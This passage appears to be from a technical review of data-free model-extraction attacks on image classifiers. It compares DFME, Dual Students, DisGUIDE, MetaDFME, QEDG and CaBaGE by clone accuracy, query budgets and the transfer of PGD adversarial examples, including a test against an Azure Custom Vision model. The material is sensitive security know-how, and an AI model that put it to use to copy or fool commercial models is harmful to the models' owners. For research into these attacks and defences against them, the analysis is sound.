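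Measuring the distance image by image also understates the quality of DFME's gradients, because their random errors partly cancel over many images. The error from using a second clone is systematic, so averaging doesn't remove it. If both clones make the same mistake, their gradient misses it on every image. The measurement is good evidence that the two-clone gradient is better for a single image, but how much this helps the attack depends on how accurate the clones are.

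### Dual Students against DFME

Dual Students keeps DFME's one generator step and five clone steps per round, but avoids the queries that DFME uses to train the generator, which are two sevenths of DFME's total. Beetham and colleagues attacked ResNet-34 victims with ResNet-18 clones, using 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 2 million for each of the other tasks. The Dual Students figures are for the average of the two clones' outputs.

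| Task | Victim | DFME, soft labels | Dual Students, soft labels | DFME, hard labels | Dual Students, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.66% | 99.15% | 99.36% | 97.85% | 99.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.84% | 85.17% | 91.17% | 48.91% | 80.53% |
| GTSRB | 97.21% | 96.35% | 96.40% | 85.69% | 93.20% |
| SVHN | 96.20% | 95.33% | 95.72% | 93.87% | 95.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.10% | 91.34% | 68.40% | 78.72% |
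| CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 26.46% | 45.32% | 6.91% | 9.77% |

Dual Students beats DFME in every comparison, with the largest gains where DFME is weak. The results have no error margins, so the smallest differences mean little. Dual Students does less well against DFMS. With soft labels on CIFAR-10, it reaches 91.34%, about the same as the 91.24% that Sanyal and colleagues reported for DFMS using drawn shapes. With hard labels, DFMS is well ahead at 84.51%.

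On CIFAR-100 with hard labels, Dual Students almost completely fails, while DFMS-HL reached 35.78% against the same victim. Beetham and colleagues attribute the failure to class imbalance in the generated images. On CIFAR-10 the images were spread more evenly across classes than DFME's, but on CIFAR-100 some classes hardly appeared, and the same ones were missing in several runs. Images can make the two clones disagree without covering all hundred classes, and Dual Students has no loss that encourages class diversity.

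Beetham and colleagues also recorded how many queries each attack needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10 with soft labels. If the second clone's only effect were to remove the queries used for gradient estimates, Dual Students would need five sevenths as many queries as DFME.

| Accuracy | DFME | Five sevenths of DFME's queries | Dual Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.89 million | 3.49 million | 3.57 million |
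| 80% | 7.02 million | 5.01 million | 5.54 million |
| 85% | 11.56 million | 8.26 million | 6.43 million |

Up to 80%, the skipped queries account for the whole saving. The clones did not learn faster from each labelled image, even though the generator had a better gradient. At 85% the saving is larger, but the learning-rate schedule could be the reason. DFME cuts its learning rates at 2, 6 and 10 million queries, and Dual Students takes most of its settings from DFME. Dual Students passed 85% shortly after 6 million queries, and DFME did so shortly after 10 million.

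A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence for the disagreement images themselves. Beetham and colleagues took a clone that DFMS-HL had finished training, paired it with an untrained second clone and a new generator, and ran Dual Students for 1 million more queries. The first clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.61% to 85.06%, without averaging the two clones' outputs. They didn't try another million queries with DFMS-HL alone, but Sanyal and colleagues had found, on another victim, that DFMS-HL stops improving within 8 million. On CIFAR-100, the same fine-tuning added only 0.6 points.

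Dual Students can also start without being given the victim's number of classes. The clones get a new output whenever the victim returns a new label. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, starting this way lowered accuracy from 78.72% to 74.95%.

### Using the clones to fool the victim

Beetham and colleagues also tested how often adversarial examples made on their CIFAR-10 clones fool the victim. They made the examples with PGD (projected gradient descent), which alters an image in many small steps, and changed each pixel value by at most 3/255 of its range. The table gives the success rates for attempts to cause any wrong answer and for attempts to cause a particular one.

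| Source of the clone | Any wrong class, soft labels | Any wrong class, hard labels | Chosen class, soft labels | Chosen class, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 83.59% | 54.71% | 51.97% | 31.49% |
| Dual Students | 91.04% | 62.21% | 61.96% | 33.39% |
| DFMS | 81.97% | 72.40% | 52.64% | 39.95% |

With full access to the victim, PGD produced a wrong class in 96.78% of attempts. Examples made on a separate model, trained on the same real images as the victim, succeeded in only 55.01%. The soft-label clone was a far better stand-in for the victim than this separate model, even though it was trained without real images. Micaelli and Storkey had found something similar for a student whose teacher they could inspect, but left open whether it would hold for a victim they couldn't. These results suggest that it does, at least with soft labels. Because the separate model never learned from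 the victim, the comparison doesn't show whether the clone's advantage came from the generated images or from the victim's millions of answers. A clone trained on the victim's answers to real images would have been a closer control.

Beetham and colleagues suggest that data-free clones do well partly because they train on images near the class boundaries. The hard-label results don't fit this explanation well. Dual Students and DFMS-HL produced clones of similar accuracy, 78.72% and 79.61%, but adversarial examples made on the DFMS-HL clone fooled the victim ten percentage points more often than those made on the Dual Students clone, even though DFMS-HL doesn't train its generator to produce disagreement between models. Fine-tuning the DFMS-HL clone with Dual Students raised its accuracy by more than five points but its attack success rate by only 0.7 points.

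### DisGUIDE

DisGUIDE measures disagreement by the standard deviation of the clones' probabilities, averaged over $N$ images and $K$ classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{std}\big(p^{(1)}_{ik},\, p^{(2)}_{ik}\big)$$

Here $p^{(1)}_{ik}$ is the first clone's probability that image $i$ belongs to class $k$. The standard deviation of two numbers is proportional to the gap between them, so with two clones this is proportional to the $\ell_1$ distance between their predictions. The standard deviation has the advantage of also working for three or more clones, but Rosenthal and colleagues used only two.

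The generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_D + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ is the class-diversity loss and $\lambda$ is 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for CIFAR-100. The first term favours images on which each clone is confident in a different class. This helps close the loophole in the diversity loss, because two clones that are completely unsure about an image don't disagree.

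In each round, the generator takes one training step and then makes 256 new images for the victim to label. Each clone takes one step on these images and three more on batches from a store of up to a million earlier ones. DisGUIDE also converts one in eight generated images to greyscale. The pair's prediction is the class with the highest probability averaged over the two clones. Rosenthal and colleagues ran every main experiment five times, and the table gives mean accuracies with 95% confidence intervals.

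| Task and labels | Queries | Victim | Both clones | One clone alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft | 20 million | 95.54% | 94.02% ± 0.25 | 93.95% ± 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, hard | 8 million | 95.54% | 87.93% ± 1.74 | 87.33% ± 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, soft | 10 million | 77.52% | 69.47% ± 0.88 | 68.84% ± 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100, hard | 10 million | 77.70% | 62.04% ± 1.03 | 60.55% ± 0.54 |

The CIFAR-100 result with hard labels is 18 points above the 43.56% that Sanyal and colleagues got from drawn shapes with the same number of queries. In that experiment the victim and the clones were all ResNet-18s, to match the earlier setting. Against a ResNet-34 victim, DisGUIDE's accuracy was 58.72%. The hard-label lead on CIFAR-10 is smaller, 3.4 points, and less certain, because the DFMS-HL figure has no error margin. (*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* later reran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 and got 81.82%,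 without an image scaling used in the original experiments.)

With soft labels on CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE passed DFME's 88.10% accuracy after an average of 3.13 million queries, compared with DFME's budget of 20 million. It matched DFMS-SL's 91.24% after 7.01 million. These comparisons somewhat favour DisGUIDE because they count its queries only until its clones first reached the target accuracy, but count the other attack's whole budget. An attacker would need labelled test images to know when the clones had reached that accuracy. Still, the sixfold difference from DFME is too large for this to explain.

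Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024) also measured DisGUIDE's fidelity in *CaBaGE*, a later attack from the same group. On CIFAR-10, the clones' predictions matched the victim's on 96.82% of test images with soft labels and 89.38% with hard labels.

### Where the improvement comes from

Averaging two clones explains little of DisGUIDE's accuracy. It adds between 0.07 and 1.5 points, and one clone alone still beats the earlier attacks. The small gain also suggests that the clones share many errors. If each were right on 87.33% of images and their errors were independent, exactly one would be right on 22% of images, leaving many mistakes that averaging could fix, but the actual gain was 0.6 points.

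The role of replay is harder to judge because Rosenthal and colleagues never tested the method without it. With soft labels and 8 million queries on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from about 92.3% with one replayed batch per round to 93.7% with five, while the running time rose from 7 to 15 hours. The number of stored images made little difference, as accuracy was 93.06% with 50,000 images and 93.36% with a million.

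That second result casts doubt on the usual reason for replay. Kariyappa and colleagues introduced it in MAZE to stop the clone from forgetting old images. But a store of 50,000 images holds only the last 195 of more than 31,000 batches, so nearly all the old images are gone. Replay in DisGUIDE probably helps mainly by giving the clones more training steps on recent images without further queries.

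Dual Students needs such steps badly. With one clone step per generator step, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.59%. With four it was 91.12%, with five 91.34%, and with ten only 76.05%. DisGUIDE also takes four clone steps per generator step, but three of them are free. The same 20 million queries therefore pay for very different amounts of training (the Dual Students row assumes DFME's batches of 256):

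| Attack | Generator steps | Steps per clone | CIFAR-10 accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 11,200 | 55,800 | 88.10% |
| Dual Students | 15,600 | 78,100 | 91.34% |
| DisGUIDE | 78,100 | 312,500 | 94.02% |

But more replay does not always help. *CaBaGE* reports that raising the number of replayed batches first helped and then hurt when DisGUIDE copied a simple network trained on MNIST, and hurt throughout with a VGG-16 trained on SVHN. Its tables contradict the VGG-16 finding, listing 79.96% with three batches and 88.37% with twelve.

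Greyscale images made no clear difference to accuracy with soft labels (93.36% with the images and 93.25% without). With hard labels, accuracy rose from 85.54% ± 2.47 without the images to 87.93% ± 1.74 with them, but the intervals overlap, so this gain could also be due to chance.

Rosenthal and colleagues report no run without the diversity loss and none with a single clone, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Comparing the two attacks gives a rough idea of what the diversity loss might contribute. Against ResNet-34 victims trained on CIFAR-100, with hard labels, Dual Students reached 9.77% with 20 million queries and DisGUIDE 58.72% with 10 million. Both use two clones, so the second clone can't explain the difference. The diversity loss is the most likely cause, given how uneven Dual Students' images were, but the attacks also differ in their use of replay and greyscale and in their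 learning rates.

### Whether the estimates were needed

An attacker doesn't need gradient estimates on these tasks, and even exact gradients from the victim might not help much. MEGEX, which is DFME with the victim's true gradient, reached 92.3% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, one point more than Dual Students. DisGUIDE did better than MEGEX without using the victim's gradient, so beyond a certain point the other parts of an attack seem to matter more than the generator's gradient.

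The results also weaken the original argument for estimating gradients, which was that a clone with random weights can't guide the generator at the start. DisGUIDE starts with two such clones, which at first disagree only by chance. Yet its accuracy rose steeply over the first 2 million queries, while DFME needed about 6 million to reach a reasonable level. Training on the victim's answers evidently makes the clones informative early enough to guide the generator.

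None of this proves that a second clone is better than a gradient estimate for the same number of queries. The natural comparison would be DFME with replay and a diversity loss, which neither paper includes. Other substitutes for gradient estimates may also save queries. Zhang et al. (2023), in *IDEAL*, also train a generator without querying the victim, and report beating DFME by 5.83% on CIFAR-10 with a fiftieth of its queries. But *CaBaGE* points out that IDEAL's code sends the victim altered copies of each image and counts them as one query. On CIFAR-10 there can be 162 copies per image, which would raise the query count from a fiftieth of DFME's to about three times DFME's.

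DisGUIDE trains its generator without querying the victim, but it still needs many of the victim's answers to train the clones. In *CaBaGE*, its accuracy was 18.05% after 250,000 queries to a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, not far above guessing. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) allowed only 5,000 queries, and the images from both DFME and DisGUIDE still looked like random noise. At 256 queries per round, DisGUIDE would use up that limit in fewer than twenty rounds. The attacker could run more generator steps in each round without making more queries, but the generator would be learning from two clones that had still learned very little about the victim.

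## MetaDFME: not knowing when to stop

The generator in a data-free attack changes every round, so the clone keeps training on different images, and its accuracy on real ones can fall as well as rise. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) point out that an attacker without labelled test images cannot measure these swings, and so cannot tell when the clone is most accurate and should be saved. When they ran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 with hard labels, the clone's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. Their attack, MetaDFME, trains the generator differently to keep the clone's accuracy steadier.

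### How much the stopping time matters

The same problem was already known in data-free distillation. In *Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay*, Binici, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) show a CIFAR-10 student whose accuracy peaked in the 8th of 100 epochs and then declined. They treat the stopping time as random, so they report a student's mean accuracy over all epochs as well as its best. With the distillation method DAFL, the mean on CIFAR-10 was 62.6% and the best was 92.0%. However, the slow start of training lowers this mean, as do any later swings. Even a student trained on the real images averaged only 89.0%, with a best of 95.2%.

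An attacker can stop when the query budget runs out, and that budget is usually fixed in advance. DisGUIDE cuts its learning rates after 40% and 80% of the budget, so the networks change less with each step towards the end. Rosenthal and colleagues noted that the attacker cannot pick out the best clone, and they compared the final accuracy of their DisGUIDE runs with the highest accuracy each run reached. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, the final accuracy averaged 87.93% and the highest averaged 88.94%. In their other three settings, the difference was less than half a point. An attacker who used up the budget would therefore have lost, on average, about one point at most. The problem is more serious for someone who has to stop early, perhaps because the victim's owner blocks the account.

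The learning-rate schedule may also explain part of the gap between 51.43% and 74.10%. If Nguyen and colleagues kept DisGUIDE's schedule for their budget of 10 million queries, the second cut in the learning rate came at 8 million, between the two stopping times.

### An inner loop and an outer update

MetaDFME keeps DisGUIDE's two clones, its two generator losses and its replay of old images. What it adds comes from meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any of several related tasks in a few steps. In MetaDFME each round counts as a task, namely to make images on which the two clones, as they are at that moment, disagree. With $\theta$ for the generator's weights and $\mathcal{L}_G$ for its loss, a round goes as follows:

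1. *Copying.* The attacker makes a copy of the generator, with weights $\hat\theta = \theta$.
2. *Inner loop.* The copy takes two training steps, $\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_G(\hat\theta)$, with $\alpha = 0.0001$.
3. *Outer update.* The original moves towards the adapted copy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\hat\theta - \theta)$.
4. *Clone training.* The adapted copy makes 256 images, the victim labels them, and the clones train on these and on replayed images. The next round starts with a fresh copy of the original.

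The extra generator training takes computing time but no queries. The original generator is meant to learn from round to round what useful images have in common, and the copy to add whatever the current clones need. Nguyen and colleagues call the common part "meta-representations" and expect it to make the images change less between rounds.

The outer update is an algorithm called Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced as a cheap form of meta-learning. Computing exactly how the starting weights affect the loss after the inner loop requires second derivatives. Reptile avoids them by using the distance the copy has moved. With one inner step of plain gradient descent, that distance is $-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_G(\theta)$, and the outer update is just ordinary training with the smaller learning rate $\epsilon\alpha$. A second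 step makes a difference. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients on the two steps' batches, both taken at the starting weights, and let $H_2$ be the matrix of second derivatives for the second batch. Then

$$\hat\theta - \theta \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\big(g_1 + g_2 - \alpha H_2\, g_1\big).$$

The gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ lower the loss as in ordinary gradient descent. On average, the last term moves the weights toward values where the two gradients point in more similar directions, so that a step on one batch also helps with the other.

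This explains why a generator trained with Reptile should adapt quickly, but not why its images should change less from one round to the next. The loss has no term that penalises such changes, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure them, so the evidence for a smaller shift is indirect and comes from the clone's accuracy.

*Momentum Adversarial Distillation* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2022) presents a distillation method that does this more directly. It keeps a second generator whose weights are a moving average of the first one's, updated by $\tilde\theta \leftarrow 0.95\,\tilde\theta + 0.05\,\theta$, and trains the student on images from both. MetaDFME's outer update can be rewritten as $\theta \leftarrow (1-\epsilon)\theta + \epsilon\hat\theta$. This is also a moving average, except that the fast-moving copy restarts from the average in every round. Any gain in steadiness could therefore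 come from slowing the generator down and have little to do with meta-learning. Running DisGUIDE with a lower generator learning rate would have tested this, but Nguyen and colleagues report no such run.

The MetaDFME paper compares different numbers of inner steps on CIFAR-10. One step gave a final accuracy of 81.00%, two gave 85.24% and five gave 83.22%, while the attack time rose from 3.7 to 4.4 and then 6.5 hours. The one-step result is close to DisGUIDE's 81.82%, as expected if the benefit comes from the second step. But the three accuracy curves looked much alike over the whole attack, so the final differences may depend mostly on where each run happened to end.

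### Accuracy at the end and along the way

MetaDFME and DisGUIDE received hard labels and the same query budgets: 1.2 million for MNIST, 2 million for SVHN, and 10 million each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. DFME received soft labels and two to three times as many queries. The table gives each clone's accuracy when its budget ran out.

| Task | Victim | MetaDFME | DisGUIDE, rerun | DFME, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
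| MNIST | 95.06% | 90.26% | 79.96% | 55.77% |
| SVHN | 96.48% | 95.66% | 95.40% | 86.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.55% | 85.24% | 81.82% | 59.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.28% | 56.42% | 50.21% | 24.26% |

Nguyen and colleagues tested the clones every 200 rounds and averaged the results within each quarter of the budget to get steadier figures. The next table shows these averages with their 95% confidence intervals.

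| Quarter of the budget | MetaDFME, CIFAR-10 | DisGUIDE, CIFAR-10 | MetaDFME, CIFAR-100 | DisGUIDE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.39% ± 5.50 | 41.90% ± 3.48 | 21.76% ± 3.27 | 12.94% ± 1.71 |
| Second | 76.37% ± 0.46 | 61.20% ± 2.01 | 45.35% ± 0.63 | 27.39% ± 1.63 |
| Third | 81.52% ± 0.25 | 73.40% ± 0.80 | 53.46% ± 0.29 | 38.21% ± 0.63 |
| Fourth | 82.95% ± 0.35 | 80.94% ± 0.73 | 55.54% ± 0.18 | 46.47% ± 0.78 |

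MetaDFME's clearest advantage is speed. On CIFAR-10 it reached 75% accuracy after about 2 million queries, and it led DisGUIDE by an average of 15 points in the second quarter of the run. By the last quarter the lead had shrunk to two points. The lead in final accuracy was larger, at 3.42 points, because MetaDFME's run happened to end more than two points above its own recent average. On CIFAR-100 the lead averaged nine points over the last quarter, which is more than the gap in final accuracy.

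The intervals show how precisely the *average* is known, but an attacker who stops at one particular moment gets a single result, and single results vary more. At 256 queries per round, each quarter of a 10-million-query attack contains about 49 tests, so the standard deviation of single results is about 3.6 times the printed ± figure. In the last quarter on CIFAR-10, this standard deviation is 2.6 points for DisGUIDE and 1.2 for MetaDFME. The difference is real, but much smaller than the 23 points between the two stopping times in the opening example. A single result of 51.43% in the third quarter would alone have widened DisGUIDE's interval to about ±0.9, more than the ±0.80 in the table. The example therefore probably comes from a different run, and a fall that deep must be rare.

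Some of the spread also comes from accuracy improving within a quarter. DisGUIDE's accuracy was still climbing in the last two quarters, and a rising curve has a wider spread than a flat one even if it never dips. MetaDFME's wide interval in the first quarter probably has the same cause, although Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator is still searching for its meta-representations. DFME has some of the narrowest intervals on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to its slow learning.

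### The range of pixel values

The generators in DFME, DisGUIDE and MetaDFME all produce pixel values between −1 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues found that the DisGUIDE experiments also scaled the victim's data to that range, which the DisGUIDE paper doesn't mention. This means the generated images automatically match the brightness scale the victim was trained on. An attacker would rarely know the exact range, so Nguyen and colleagues left the scaling out of all their experiments, including the reruns of older attacks.

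If the victim had been trained on pixel values between 0 and 1, as many image libraries supply them, half of the generator's range would lie outside the victim's training range. A pixel value of −0.5, for example, would be darker than black. The victim would still label such images, but those labels may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary images.

It's debatable how much knowledge the scaling gives the attacker. Truong and colleagues stated their assumption that a victim accepts only a set range of values, such as −1 to 1, and built DFME's generator to stay within it. A web service that takes ordinary image files has a public range, 0 to 255, and does its own conversion, so the attacker only has to rescale the generator's output. The objection is stronger for a model that takes raw numbers, where the attacker may have to guess the scale.

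Rosenthal and colleagues had tested a related case, in which the attacker doesn't know how the service normalises pixel values. Services often do this using the average and spread of their training images. With soft labels and 8 million queries on CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE reached 93.36% without this knowledge and 93.45% with it. Knowing the normalisation therefore made little difference in this test, but the test doesn't cover an attacker whose images are on the wrong scale to begin with.

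### Why the older attacks did worse

Without the scaling, DFME reached 59.09% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, while Truong and colleagues originally reported 89.9% with the same number of queries. DisGUIDE fell less, from 87.93% with 8 million queries to 81.82% with 10 million. On CIFAR-100, with the same type of victim and query budget as before, its accuracy fell from 62.04% to 50.21%.

It's unclear whether not knowing the range caused these drops, because Nguyen and colleagues don't report the same attack with and without scaling, and other settings may have changed too. The generator's learning rate is the most worrying of these settings. They say the attacks' generators were trained with Adam at an initial rate of 0.1, and they list no other rate for the reruns. DFME originally used 0.0005 and DisGUIDE 0.0001. If the reruns really used 0.1, their generators took steps 200 and 1,000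 times as large, which could cause both low accuracy and large swings. MetaDFME's inner loop ran at 0.0001. In a shorter test of MetaDFME, accuracy was lowest when the copy adapted at 0.1 and the original learned at 0.0001.

(The 0.1 is puzzling even for MetaDFME. If it is the $\epsilon$ of the outer update, the original moves a tenth of the way towards the copy. If it is a learning rate for Adam, which rescales every update, a weight could move by about 0.1 in one round, hundreds of times further than the copy had moved.)

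DFME's results on easy tasks also suggest that task difficulty wasn't the only problem. Its 86.25% on SVHN is barely above the 84.1% that Truong and colleagues got from random noise, though with a different victim. On MNIST it reached 55.77%, where Beetham and colleagues had reported 99.15%. A wrong pixel range and an unsuitable learning rate could each cause such failures. Miura and colleagues had obtained 80.6% on CIFAR-10 with DFME's original code and only 20 million queries, so 59.09% is not typical of the attack under its intended settings. The rerun is good evidence that DFME can fail badly when conditions change, but it doesn't show how many of the missing 31 points are due to the pixel range.

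MetaDFME's lead is in doubt for the same reason. Its accuracy of 85.24% is higher than DisGUIDE's in the rerun but lower than DisGUIDE's original result, which used 2 million fewer queries. MetaDFME's accuracy with scaled inputs is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues also treat DisGUIDE as the best existing attack, although Rosenthal and colleagues had by then reported higher hard-label accuracy for its successor, *CaBaGE*.

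### Larger images

Nguyen and colleagues tested MetaDFME only on datasets with at most a hundred classes and images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. They say they lacked the time to test it on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. They are also unsure whether every dataset has common features for the generator to learn, or what the meta-representations are.

Do and colleagues' results suggest that ImageNet would be a hard test of steadiness in particular. Their averaged generator did not learn well on it at first, even with full access to the teacher. They suspect that the generator has too many ways to succeed. If the teacher is confident in one class out of a thousand, the student can disagree by predicting any of the other 999, and the generator may jump between these solutions from one update to the next. They got around this by giving the generator a target class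 and rewarding it when the teacher classified the image as that class. Training with this reward requires the teacher's gradient, which an attacker who can only query the victim would have to estimate or replace with a clone's.

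## QEDG, CaBaGe and DiMEx: attacks designed for fewer queries

At the start of a data-free attack, the generator has random weights and produces noise. The victim returns nearly the same output for every image, so the clone learns little and is of little use for training the generator. In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) call this the cold-start problem and estimate that it wastes thousands of queries.

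A small query budget can run out before the cold start is over. With DFME, 2,000 queries are enough for only one update of the generator. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, DFME and DisGUIDE produced clones of a CIFAR-10 victim that were 10.5% and 12.6% accurate after 5,000 queries, little better than guessing. The cold start explains why these attacks fail on tiny budgets, but not why they need millions of queries, since a few thousand are a negligible part of a budget of 20 million and DisGUIDE's clones were still poor after 250,000. QEDG and CaBaGE therefore try to learn more from each answer throughout the attack, while DiMEx avoids the cold start by using a generator someone else has already trained.

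IDEAL was an earlier attempt to extract a model with few queries. In each round, Zhang et al. trained a new generator to make images that the clone confidently assigns to chosen classes. They reported 68.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 hard-label queries, but Rosenthal and colleagues got only 20.40% after they stopped IDEAL's code from sending the victim altered copies of images without counting them as queries.

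### QEDG: images near the clone's boundary

An attacker learns little from querying an image the clone is already confident about, because the victim will often give the same label. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the main weakness of IDEAL. Its attack, QEDG (query-efficient data generation), trains the generator to make images near the clone's decision boundary, where the clone and victim are more likely to disagree. QEDG needs only hard labels and a single clone.

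The generator's loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + 0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

The first is the cross-entropy between the clone's prediction and a class chosen in advance, as in IDEAL. The second, the "harmony" loss, is the variance of the clone's $K$ class probabilities, averaged over the $N$ images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(C_k(x_i) - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

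With ten classes, the variance is 0.09 for an image on which the clone is certain, 0.04 for an even split between two classes and 0 for an even split between all ten. On its own, this loss would therefore push every image towards an even split between all ten classes and leave the boundaries between pairs of classes unexplored. The diversity loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ counteracts this by rewarding differences between images of the same class.

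A round of the attack has three steps:

1. The generator trains against the clone, without queries.
2. The victim labels one batch of 256 new images, and the attacker stores the images with their labels.
3. The clone trains on everything in the store. Where it disagrees with the victim's label, it trains on the original image with five times the usual weight. Where it agrees, it trains on a flipped or rotated copy and keeps the old label.

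The altered copies in the last step give the clone new examples without new queries. This works only if the victim would give each copy the same label as the original. Pei and colleagues checked this for images the two models agreed on, and report that the victim's labels rarely changed.

The QEDG paper compared its attack with IDEAL and with DFTA, another attack that trains its generator on the clone. The victims were ResNet-34 networks and the clones were ResNet-18s.

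| Task | QEDG | DFTA | IDEAL | Queries: QEDG | Queries: DFTA and IDEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.24% | 64.42% | 58.82% | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.95% | 46.95% | 22.48% | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| SVHN | 66.58% | 57.42% | 60.71% | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.86% | 39.45% | 33.88% | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.32% | 20.08% | 18.21% | 200,000 | 400,000 |

QEDG did better on every task with fewer queries, but a CIFAR-10 classifier that is wrong more than half the time is of little use to a thief. Its fidelity is low too. Pei and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

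$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. The reported kappa on CIFAR-10 is 39.45%. If the victim predicts the ten classes about equally often, $p_e$ is 0.1, so the clone and victim agreed on about 45% of test images.

The clones look more useful for preparing adversarial examples. PGD examples made on the CIFAR-10 clone fooled the victim in 78.64% of attempts. However, the alterations could be as large as 32/255 of the pixel range. At that size, even examples made on a clone with 11.92% accuracy, produced by an older attack called DaST, succeeded in 47.24% of attempts. When the attacker had to produce a specific wrong answer, QEDG's success rate fell to 31.33%, barely above IDEAL's 30.83%.

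Tests of the separate components only weakly support the idea behind QEDG. On CIFAR-10, the diversity loss alone gave 40.8% accuracy, and the harmony loss alone 23.1%. Adding the harmony loss to the diversity loss lowered accuracy to 38.8%. The harmony loss helped only when the altered copies were also used, raising accuracy from 41.9% to 43.8%. Without error margins, a gain that small could be due to chance. Spreading the images out seems to matter much more than moving them towards the boundary.

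Pei and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of queries for a victim that sometimes answers wrongly. If an attack needs $q$ correct answers to succeed with probability $1-\delta$, and each answer is wrong with probability at most $\phi < 1/2$, then

$$Q = \frac{8}{(1-2\phi)^2}\; q \,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries are enough to succeed with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The attacker repeats each query and takes the majority answer. With $q = 10{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a tenth of the answers wrong, the bound is about 1.5 million. It also assumes that the errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a victim that gives the same wrong answer every time. And because the theorem takes $q$ as given, it can't explain why QEDG in particular should need few queries.

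### A test on Microsoft Azure

Pei and colleagues also attacked a classifier on Microsoft's Azure Custom Vision service, which trains a classifier on a customer's labelled images and lets the customer query it without revealing its architecture or weights. They uploaded MNIST and used a ResNet-18 as the clone. QEDG with 20,000 queries was about as accurate as DFTA with 100,000, and its accuracy improved further with more queries. Zhang et al. had earlier used IDEAL to attack an Azure classifier of MNIST digits, with a small LeNet as the clone, and reported over 98% accuracy after 10,000 queries. The actual number of queries may be twice that if their code also sent mirrored copies of the images in this experiment.

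These tests show that the attacks work through an ordinary commercial interface, where rounding might erase MAZE's tiny changes to pixel values. But in QEDG's test the researchers owned the victim and had chosen its training data, and MNIST is among the easiest tasks in the field. The result is weak evidence of how well QEDG would copy a company's classifier of harder images, for which its 43.86% on CIFAR-10 is a better guide.

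### CaBaGE: several generators and balanced classes

CaBaGe keeps DisGUIDE's two clones and its losses, but changes how the attacker makes, chooses and reuses images. Eight generators each produce an eighth of every batch. If one makes too many frog images, the class-diversity loss pushes the others to make fewer. The batch stays the same size, so the extra generators add almost no computing time.

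Before each query, the generators make 1,000 images and the attacker sends only 250 of them. The attacker sorts the images into classes by the clones' predictions and takes equal numbers from each class, starting with the images on which the clones disagree most. The store of old images also has a section for each class. When a section is full, the attacker is more likely to drop images that are easy for the clones to classify. Each round includes three generator steps, one clone step on new images and twelve on stored ones. Like Dual Students, CaBaGe can start without knowing the number of classes, although Rosenthal and colleagues call this setting new.

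The table shows results with hard labels and small query budgets. DisGUIDE normally takes three replay steps per round, so Rosenthal and colleagues also ran it with twelve, the number CaBaGE uses.

| Task and victim | Queries | Victim | CaBaGE | DisGUIDE | DisGUIDE, twelve replay steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AlexNet | 25,000 | 99.35% | 85.31% | 18.11% | 74.10% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 100,000 | 95.28% | 78.09% | 75.83% | 76.05% |
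| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 250,000 | 93.85% | 26.03% | 18.05% | 22.04% |
| ImageNet subset, AlexNet | 250,000 | 72.96% | 46.83% | 18.92% | 43.11% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 2 million | 77.52% | 43.75% | 32.65% | 34.71% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 2 million | 59.28% | 15.36% | 11.87% | 13.70% |

The largest gains, on MNIST and the ImageNet subset, come mostly from the extra replay. On CIFAR-100, more replay added two points, and the class-balanced store and the eight generators then added four each. A single generator is presumably more likely to neglect some classes when there are a hundred to cover.

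The evidence for the filter that chooses which images to send is much weaker. Rosenthal and colleagues added the filter last when they tested it on 17 combinations of task and victim, and accuracy rose in eight and fell in nine. They suggest that the filter makes the results more stable.

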